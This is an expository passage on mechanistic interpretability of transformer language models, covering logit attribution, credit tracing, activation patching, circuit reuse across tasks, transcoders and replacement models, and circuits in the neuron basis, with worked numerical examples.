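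Suppose the stream's first coordinate is 1 at the last position of a text, and its second coordinate is 1 wherever the token is a name. Suppose also that the query-key matrix's only non-zero entry is 32, in row 1 and column 2. The last position then scores 32/8 = 4 with a name and 0 with any other token. If one of ten positions holds a name, the softmax gives that position 86% of the attention. If the output-value matrix also maps the name's vector to the name's unembedding vector, the head copies the name to the output. In models that rotate queries and keys, such as Llama, a rotation comes between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so the head has a different query-key matrix for every distance between two tokens.

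An MLP's weights have a similar interpretation, which Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use it to write heads and MLPs in the same form. Without biases, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σⱼ σ(x · kⱼ) vⱼ

Neuron j's input weights kⱼ act as a key, and its output weights vⱼ as a value. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds. With the key (1, −1), the value (0, 2) and a σ that sets negative numbers to zero, the input (3, 1) gives a match of 2, so the neuron adds (0, 4). The input (1, 3) gives a match of −2, so the neuron adds nothing. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 key-value pairs.

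| | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| What it selects among | Positions in the text | Neurons |
| Keys and values | Computed from the text | Fixed weights |
| Selection weights | Softmax, so they sum to one | σ, applied to each neuron separately |

To express a neuron's value in words, researchers take its dot product with every token's unembedding vector and list the highest-scoring tokens. This list can be misleading when the neuron's activation is negative, because the neuron then adds the opposite of its value. Activations can be strongly negative in many recent models, which have gated MLPs where each neuron multiplies two matches. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found negative activations in nearly half of the components that carry a prediction in such models. The tokens listed for these components are the ones they make less likely.

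The unembedding is also a poor dictionary for the middle of the network, where the stream does not yet represent tokens the way it does at the end. Oskin built a separate dictionary for each layer by placing every token at a fixed position in many texts and averaging the vectors that the layer's MLP then received. This requires running the model but no training. With this dictionary, a neuron's input weights identified about 59% of the eight tokens that drive it most strongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. For tokens further down the ranking, the predictions were worse than chance. About three quarters of what drives a neuron did not correspond to any category of tokens, so the weights reveal only its clearest triggers.

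### Crediting components in a recorded run

Direct logit attribution uses the recorded updates to calculate how much each component contributed to a token's score. If c is a component's update at the last position, its credit for token t is

credit = c · (γ ⊙ (Uₜ − Ū)) / s

Here Uₜ is the token's unembedding vector, Ū is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, γ is the learned scale of the final normalization, and s is its recorded scale. (With LayerNorm, c also has its mean subtracted.) Chen and colleagues subtract Ū because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. To find out why a model preferred one token to another, they replace Ū with the other token's vector.

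The earlier toy model ended with the stream (3, 3), whose root mean square is 3. Suppose its vocabulary has three tokens, "fish", "bread" and "rain", with unembedding vectors (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (1, 1). With learned scales of 1, the credits are:

| Update | "fish" alone | "fish" against the average token | "fish" against "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (2, 1) | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
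| Attention (1, −1) | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| MLP (0, 3) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The embedding adds 1.33 to the score of "fish", but it adds the same amount to the score of "bread", so it does not affect which word scores higher. Credits are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which scores they are comparing.

Credits can also be negative, which makes it hard to say how many components a prediction depends on. Suppose six components have credits of 4, 3, 2, 1, −2 and −3. It takes two of them to reach 90% of the net total of 5, three to reach 90% of the positive total of 10, and five to reach 90% of the absolute total of 15. Oskin made the same comparison in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, counting each neuron and each single channel of a head as a component, for 46,080 in all. The median prediction needed 53 components by the net total, 11,974 by the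 positive total and 23,971 by the absolute total. A claim that thousands of components produce one word may therefore depend entirely on which total is used.

### Tracing credit through the whole model

Direct logit attribution misses indirect contributions, such as those of a head that helps only by changing where a later head attends. Chen and colleagues extend the calculation backwards to include them. They fix all attention weights and neuron activations at the values recorded in a run. Each update is then a weighted sum of values, and each match between an input and a key is a sum over the earlier updates that made up the input. This turns the model into a single linear graph for that run.

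The procedure starts with each component's credit for the predicted token. It divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, or an MLP's credit among its neurons, according to how much each contributed. It then passes these shares to the earlier components that produced the matches and values. For a head, equal thirds go through the query, key and value. This repeats until all the credit reaches the embeddings. The procedure needs only one run of the model and no training or gradients.

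Suppose a neuron has a credit of 1 and a match of 2, to which component A contributed 3 and component B contributed −1. Splitting the credit in proportion means dividing each contribution by the match, which gives A 1.5 and B −0.5. Repeated over many layers, this could make credits grow very large, so Chen and colleagues never let the divisor fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which is 3.2 here. A then gets 0.94 and B gets −0.31. This keeps the method stable, but the total credit falls from 1 to 0.63.

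Even the exact shares may not predict the effect of an intervention. Removing A would lower the match to −1, and a neuron that sets negative numbers to zero would then add nothing, so the loss would be 1 instead of 1.5. The graph describes how the model reached its prediction in that run, but removing A would lead to a different selection, which the graph doesn't cover.

In practice, the two measures often agree on which components matter most. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues compared a component's strength in the graph with the rise in perplexity after cutting its connections to later heads or MLPs. Average rank correlations within layers were 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to MLPs. But they tested only about five components per layer and chose them to span the range of scores, which makes a high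 correlation easier to obtain.

The name-completion task in GPT-2 Small was a harder test, because intervention experiments had already established many of the connections. Each prompt contains one name twice. Some heads detect the repetition and pass a signal to the inhibition heads, which change the name-mover heads' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. In the median case, the graph ranked an inhibition head first among the heads feeding those queries, but only tenth among those feeding the keys.

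It also gave high credit to components in the first layer, which the known circuit did not explain. Chen and colleagues therefore ran similar prompts in which no name repeats, so the inhibition mechanism isn't needed. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 then appeared in the traced connections 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while components in the first layer appeared almost as often as before. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer components act like a constant bias, contributing the same thing whether or not the task is present. These components did contribute to the output, but the second set of prompts was needed to find out that their credit didn't help explain how the model picks the right name.

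### What interventions add

Ablation tests whether a prediction depends on a component's output, and patching tests whether that output differs between two texts in a way that affects the prediction. If a component outputs the same vector for every text, removing that vector could ruin every prediction, but patching it from one text to another would have no effect.

Ordinary patching shows that a component matters but not which later component uses its output. Path patching isolates a single connection. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe it as four runs on two texts, A and B, which might differ only in who gives someone a ring:

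1. Run the model on A and record every component's output.
2. Do the same for B.
3. Run B again with the sending head's output from A. Hold all other later heads at their recorded outputs for B and let only the receiving head recompute its output.
4. Run B once more with the receiving head's new output and measure how the logits change.

Merullo and colleagues patch only connections between heads and let every MLP recompute, so some of the measured effect may pass through MLPs.

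Interventions also show how far to trust credits. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest credit, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their combined credit, a shortfall Oskin attributes to self-repair. Removing components also shortens the final stream, and the normalization can then raise all the logits together. In the released GPT-2, this made the measured loss negative. Oskin therefore measures the margin between the predicted token and its closest rival.

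In a stricter test, Oskin kept a few components at the last position and set all the others there to zero. After excluding predictions that the model could make from the token's embedding alone, a search found a set that still produced the same token for 115 of 150 predictions. The median set had eight components, and eight random components never produced the same token. But two searches from different starting points usually found different sets, and a fifth of these pairs shared no components. A set that is sufficient for a prediction is therefore not necessarily the one the model normally relies on.

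### Content or support

A component can matter because it carries information about the text or because later layers need some output from it, whatever the text says. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, separate these roles by intervening on the same component in two ways. They either replace its update at the last token with its update from another prompt (a swap) or set it to zero. Y is the margin between the correct answer and a chosen wrong one. The size of each effect is

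I_swap = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / (2 Var(Y))

I_zero = average of (Y − Y_zero)² / (2 Var(Y))

and the contrast is δ = I_swap − I_zero. If δ is positive, wrong content does more harm than no content, so later layers must be using what the component carries. A negative δ means that the absence of an update does more harm than the wrong one. Suppose Y has a variance of 8 across prompts, a swap changes it by 2 every time, and zeroing changes it by 1. Then I_swap is 4/16 = 0.25, I_zero is 1/16 = 0.06, and δ is 0.19.

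Li and Janson treat damage from false information as a flaw in ablation scores, but Guo and colleagues use it as a measurement, because false content in a component can do damage only if later layers use that content. A swap can also damage the model simply by being unusual, so they take each replacement from one of the ten most similar prompts, judged by Y and each layer's direct logit attribution. They also discard any component whose index exceeds 1.

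In a test of GPT-2 Small on 500 pairs of factual prompts, the first MLP had the largest swap effect of the model's 24 attention sublayers and MLPs. Swapping its update had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it, and its δ was 0.103. It ranked much lower on standard measures, at 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct logit attribution and 13th by a gradient-based method. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", inserting the first MLP's update from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from rank 1 to rank 95.

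To find out what content the MLP carries, Guo and colleagues chose pairs of prompts that shared either a subject or a relation, such as ownership or citizenship.

| I_swap | Both differ | Same relation | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.214 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
| Attention in layer 9 | 0.067 | about the same | 0.014 |

The first MLP's effect shrinks most when the relation stays the same, and the effect of attention in layer 9 (counting from zero) shrinks most when the subject stays the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that the MLP carries the relation and that the attention sublayer retrieves information about the subject.

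A simpler explanation may be that the MLP mostly passes on the identity of the last word, which often indicates the relation. The MLP's input at the last position consists of the last token's embedding and one attention update. In the Yahoo example, the swap replaces an update computed at "by" with one computed at "in".

This would also explain why the MLP's role seems to reverse in the name-completion task, where its δ is negative and the largest positive contrasts move to attention in layers 9 and 10. Prompts for this task typically end in "to", so a swap leaves the last word unchanged, and little in the MLP's output can be wrong. Guo and colleagues stress that δ depends on the task and the replacements and is not a fixed property of the component. Even so, a change in δ could come from the choice of prompts without any change in what the component computes.

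### Several jobs in one component

All these methods can give a clear answer about a head or MLP that actually does several unrelated things. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi try to separate such functions with a singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple maps:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction, with strength σₖ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The researchers give each term a mask between 0 and 1 and train the masks to turn off as many terms as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

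In GPT-2 Small, about 9% of the terms were enough for the name-completion task. The reduced model had a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original and gave the same answer 77% of the time. On a number-comparison task, a model reduced to about 5% of the terms had a similar KL divergence but gave the same answer only 33% of the time, so a low divergence did not guarantee the same behaviour.

More of the model is needed than these percentages suggest. For the output-value and MLP matrices, a masked term receives the activations from a similar prompt with a different answer, and these still contain everything the two prompts have in common. The 9% therefore mostly carries what distinguishes the two prompts.

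The decomposition gave a more detailed picture of a well-known name mover, head 6 in layer 9. One direction had an average value of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for action words such as "went" and "gave". Another responded strongly to names, especially at their first mention, where "Kevin" scored 5.2, compared with 2.1 later. A third responded to the first token of any text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to other tokens, so the label "name mover" describes at most part of what the head does.

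These patterns do not establish that the head has three separate functions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they have not worked out what each direction causes. The decomposition produces perpendicular directions whether or not the head's functions are perpendicular, so it mixes any two functions that read from overlapping directions. If two terms have equal strength, their directions are not unique. Interventions give the most convincing evidence for treating directions as units. On a pronoun task, changing the strength of one direction reliably switched the model's prediction between "he" and "she".

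### When patching a direction creates an effect

Patching one direction inside an MLP can change a prediction even when patching the whole MLP does not. For example, a model might take an input x that is either 1 or −1 and have three neurons with activations (x, x, 0). Its output is the first activation plus twice the third, so it always returns x. The second neuron reflects the input but has no effect on the output, and the third would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

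Patching the direction (0, 1, 1) from a run with x = −1 into one with x = 1 changes the activations by (0, −1, −1), from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, as if the patch had transferred the input. But the first neuron, which normally carries the input to the output, has not changed. The patch used the variation in the second neuron to activate the third, which is never active in a normal run. Patching the second and third neurons completely gives (1, −1, 0), and the output stays at 1.

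In GPT-2 Small, the layer 8 MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers but is not part of the known circuit for the name-completion task. Researchers used gradient descent to find a direction in its 3,072 activations that seemed to encode whether the repeated name came first or second. Patching this direction lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.3, while patching all the activations raised it by about 0.4.

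The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the MLP's output. About half of the direction found by the search lay in those dimensions. That half varied with the order of the names, like the second neuron in the toy model. The other half normally varied much less but could affect the prediction. Removing the ineffective half made the patch's effect about 3.3 times smaller. The search even found a suitable direction in an MLP with random weights.

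The toy model alone can't show whether a patch that changes the prediction as intended has found a meaningful direction, because with different coordinates (0, 1, 1) could look like the natural direction and the first neuron like an odd mixture. In GPT-2, the evidence against the direction is that the MLP as a whole contributes little to this signal and almost never produces the patched output on ordinary text. The risk of finding a misleading direction is greatest when a search can choose any direction. *Beyond Components* restricts its masks to fixed directions, which leaves less room for such combinations. In either case, researchers can patch the whole component for comparison and check whether the patched values occur in normal runs.

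### Whether a function carries over to other tasks

Researchers often work out what a component does by studying a single task. They call the components and connections that produce a behaviour a circuit. Identifying a circuit would be much more useful if its parts did the same work in other tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by comparing name completion with the task of giving the colour of one of three coloured objects listed in the prompt.

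The two circuits share 25 of their 32 heads (78%). In both, some heads detect that a word has been repeated, and mover heads copy an answer to the output. The circuits differ in how repetition guides the copying. In the names task, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, and a negative mover lowers that name's score. In the colours task, three other heads pass on which object the question is about.

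The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover to 78.1%.

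The researchers had identified the wrong answers for the model, so the improvement does not mean that it could almost solve the task by itself. The gain from the negative mover is close to automatic, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, because changing them made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name-completion circuit. This suggests that the two kinds of heads interact in the same way on both tasks.

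The overlap is weaker evidence, because two circuits may share components that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this possibility on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. In the paper, a task's circuit consists of the heads and MLPs that rank in the top 10% by estimated patching effect on at least half of the task's prompts.

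Two methods of estimating the effects, EAP-IG and RelP, gave similar results. The specificity gap in the table is how much more a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed.

| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's selected units that are in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

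*The first figure in each cell is for EAP-IG and the second for RelP.*

The same heads and MLPs recur in a task's circuit from prompt to prompt, but removing that circuit damages other tasks almost as much as its own. Neurons are far more specific to a task, but few recur from one prompt to the next. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, so the low specificity of heads and MLPs is not mainly due to zeros being unusual values for the model.

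In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components under EAP-IG, and 14 of them were MLPs, although MLPs make up only 4% of the model's components. One of the three shared heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the token that marks the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to the relevant words on every task. Merullo and colleagues compared only heads, so their 78% figure leaves out MLPs, which make up most of the shared set here. Their repair experiment is still informative because it tests whether the heads interact as predicted, not just whether they appear in both circuits.

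### What a catalogue of components would need

Given these results, a catalogue with one function per component is unlikely to work. Many entries for whole MLPs would record only that every task needs them. Entries for neurons would be more specific, but each of the five models has between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Oskin could name what close to half of the components in each model write.

Heads are better candidates if the entry describes an operation rather than a task. For GPT-2 Medium's negative mover head, "lowers the score of the token it attends to" fits both the name and colour tasks, but "suppresses the repeated name" fits only the name task. The entry would also have to specify when the head is active, because on the colour task this head directed most of its attention to the first token until the researchers intervened.

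Describing a component's function in terms of a single task can sometimes be justified. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removed the components found only in the addition circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. None of the other five tasks showed such a clear separation, so a proposed function needs testing on unrelated tasks as well as on the task used to identify it.

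Each entry should also name the method that produced it. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLPs. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%, so switching methods changed a circuit more than switching tasks did.

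## Replacing a component with a more readable substitute

An exact copy of an MLP is as hard to read as the original, because many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead train a second network to reproduce the MLP's outputs with more readable parts. MLPs suit this approach because they take in one vector and output one vector, so their recorded inputs and outputs can serve as training data. A substitute for an attention sublayer would also have to reproduce where each head attends.

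### How a transcoder works

The usual substitute is a transcoder, a wide MLP in which only a few hidden units are active at a time. Others had proposed the idea, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore it in detail. Their transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The equations are those of an ordinary MLP, but the hidden units are called features. Like a neuron, each feature has input weights (its encoder vector, a row of W_enc), output weights (its decoder vector, a column of W_dec) and an activation zᵢ. The difference lies in the width, with over 21,000 features for each 3,072-neuron MLP in GPT-2 Small, and in the training loss:

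loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the original MLP's. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features.

Suppose an MLP has two neurons, which add (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the residual stream. On topic A both have an activation of 1, on topic B only the first does, and on topic C only the second does. Each neuron is therefore active on two topics. A transcoder with three features, whose decoder vectors are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), can produce the same outputs with one active feature per topic. On topic A this reduces the sum of the activations from 2 to 1, so the penalty favours this solution over copying the two neurons.

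Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, have the same architecture as transcoders but are trained to reproduce their own input, the activations at one place in the model. An autoencoder trained on an MLP's output can break that output into readable features, but it doesn't show how the MLP computed them. To connect a feature before the MLP with one after it, a researcher still has to go through all the neurons in between. A transcoder replaces that step because it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

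### What one feature contributes to another

Suppose feature i belongs to the transcoder of one layer and feature j to that of a later layer. At the same token, and with the normalization scale frozen, i contributes to j's input

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ is the encoder vector of j. The dot product comes from the weights alone and is the same for every text. Only zᵢ depends on the input. If dᵢ = (0, 2) and eⱼ = (1, 1.5), the fixed part is 3, so an activation of 0.5 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 2 contributes 6. When an attention head carries the feature's output to another position, its output-value matrix enters the fixed part and its attention weight enters the variable part.

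No such split exists with an autoencoder on each side of a real MLP. A feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through the MLP's non-linear neurons, so the strength of the effect changes from text to text. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, but not whether English surnames would do the same.

Researchers can also use the fixed part to interpret a feature without any input text. Taking the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding gives a list of the tokens that activate it most directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues found "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" near the top, which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

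A large fixed connection can still be meaningless. Thousands or millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that large weights can therefore join features that never interact on real text. One remedy, from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, is to multiply the fixed part by

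average of (zᵢzⱼ) / average of zⱼ

which is zero for two features that are never active together. Unfortunately, a feature that always suppresses another is also never active at the same time, so this correction hides inhibition along with the accidents.

### The 2024 experiments

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on single layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and substituted each transcoder for the MLP it was trained on. They measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text and repeated the test with autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. For a given number of active features, the transcoders raised the loss no more than the autoencoders did. They had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have given the transcoders an advantage. The test is also mild, because even replacing the GPT-2 Small MLP with its average output raised the loss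 by only about 0.1.

To compare readability, the researchers examined 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M in random order, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, too small a difference to favour either.

A better test of understanding was to work out what a feature does without looking at any text that activates it. The researchers tried this on feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder of GPT-2 Small. They picked a token where the feature was strongly active, kept the text hidden, and traced which earlier features contributed. The contributing features at the token itself responded to semicolons. A feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 contributed from just before the token, one for surnames from before that, and one for an opening parenthesis from a few tokens earlier.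 The researchers guessed that feature 355 marks semicolons inside citations. When they uncovered the text, the token was the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

They also returned to a known case in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Keeping only a handful of transcoder features in the layer 10 MLP preserved most of the model's performance, and more than keeping the same number of neurons did. This advantage ended when they added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally and sharply reduced performance. Even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original MLP.

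### Features that write to several layers

In a model with a transcoder at every layer, one idea often appears many times. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Their cross-layer transcoder shortens such chains. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP at that layer and for every later one. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, the features and the approximate MLP output are

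aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. If a layer 1 feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for the first MLP and (0, 0.5) for the third, it adds (2, 0) to the first output and (0, 1) to the third.

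On average, a path from the prompt to the prediction had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. However, researchers can no longer extract the substitute for one MLP as a separate component, because computing the tenth MLP's output requires features from all of the first ten layers and the streams they read. The substitute also responds differently to interventions. If a researcher changes the stream at layer 5, the original tenth MLP's output may change, but the contributions to its substitute from features at layers 1 to 4 stay the same.

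Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic product at the time.

| Largest version | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token, all layers together | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (normalized) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

### Replacement models and their error terms

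A complete replacement model uses the features to produce every MLP output and runs attention as usual. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with transcoders, but it used its own set of prompts, and the choice of prompts can matter a great deal.

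Errors also build up from layer to layer, as in a model assembled from copied blocks, and the features were trained only on streams from the original model. Image models show the same pattern. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), performance stayed close to the original when substitutes replaced only the late MLPs, but degraded when they replaced those in all layers at all positions. Single-layer and cross-layer versions behaved similarly.

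Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model to study a particular prompt. As Barez and colleagues summarize it, this model keeps the attention patterns and normalization statistics from the original run and adds a correction, or error term, at every layer. If an MLP produced (3, 1) and the features give (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). All activations and scores then match the original exactly.

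That match is not evidence that the substitute is good, because features that always produced zero would match as well, with error terms equal to the complete MLP outputs. The substitute's quality depends on how much of the prediction comes through features. In graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt when the features were cross-layer, and 37% when they were single-layer. The rest began at error terms, which are unexplained. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show how the model had recognized the request.

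Freezing attention and normalization lets researchers trace a prediction backwards through the features, much as Chen and colleagues do through heads and neurons. For "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the resulting graph contained separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and others responded to sums near 92. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91, so the graph doesn't fully explain how the model adds.

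### The right output by a different mechanism

A substitute may reproduce an MLP's outputs but compute them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms return the same list.

Training particularly rewards cross-layer transcoders for matching the original model's outputs through different steps. Suppose one MLP writes "Texas" when it reads "Dallas", and a later MLP writes "Austin" when it reads "Texas". A faithful substitute has one feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a single "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" into the first output and "Austin" into the second. Its outputs would match the original's on every text about Dallas. But if a researcher erased "Texas" from the residual stream between the two layers, the original would stop producing "Austin", while the transcoder would still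 produce it.

The unfaithful version has a lower training loss. In *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty for a feature is proportional to tanh(c‖D‖a), where a is the feature's activation, ‖D‖ is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors and c is a constant. If c, the activations and the length of each written vector are all 1, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 for two features and tanh(√2) = 0.89 for the single feature. The main pressure toward the faithful version is the limited number of features, since one Texas feature can also be used for Houston and San Antonio. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a toy model of logical operations whose true computation is known. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits.

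The Copenhagen example may be a real case of a substitute getting the mechanism wrong. With single-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer version shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works the way the single-layer version shows, their cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

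The main safeguard is to intervene on the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. The case studies are a coarser check than these figures suggest, because the researchers usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

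Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to what followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the output. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, it likewise shows that the model picked option B but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

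The research group OpenMOSS has since extended the substitutes to attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the group's Complete Replacement Models, which combine transcoders with sparse attention units. For each unit, the software lists the pairs of features that made one position attend to another. A public version works on Qwen3-1.7B. Explaining attention this way could answer the "Aunt Sally" objection, though each added substitute introduces its own approximation errors.

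### Circuits in the model's own neurons

All this effort assumes that the original neurons are too tangled to use directly. Several studies from 2026 dispute that. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest circuit with which Llama 3.1 8B could still choose between forms such as "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. If m is the average lead of the correct verb form, they score a circuit C by

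faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

For m(C), every unit outside the circuit is held at its average value, and for m(∅), every unit in the model is. When the lead is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with only the units outside the circuit averaged, and 0 with all units averaged, faithfulness is 0.95. A further check showed that removing the circuit destroyed the behaviour.

About 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests, making the circuit as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse for two reasons. Some used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which do not form a privileged basis, instead of the activations inside it, and this alone made circuits about 100 times larger. They also ranked units with a noisier attribution method than that of Arora and colleagues, who linearized the model around a given run.

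In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Anthropic had already traced with cross-layer features. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing any group except "state" changed the top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

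These results conflict with *Circuit Tracing*, where both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons. But the neuron baseline in that paper just set all activations below a fixed threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the same tracing method with neurons in place of the learned features. Their own quantitative comparison is also limited, since it covers autoencoders but not transcoders and uses only four sentence templates.

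*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests transcoders directly on three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. It compares Jacobians, which describe how much a small change in each input coordinate changes each output coordinate. Two networks can produce the same output but respond differently to small input changes, so the comparison gives evidence about mechanism. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than sparse sets of neurons, and nearly all of their agreement came from features that closely resembled individual neurons.

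Anthropic, which introduced cross-layer transcoders, has also published evidence that supports analysing neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, so it seems to mix unrelated subjects when judged only by its inputs. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. In *Part 2*, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

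In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero for each token, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

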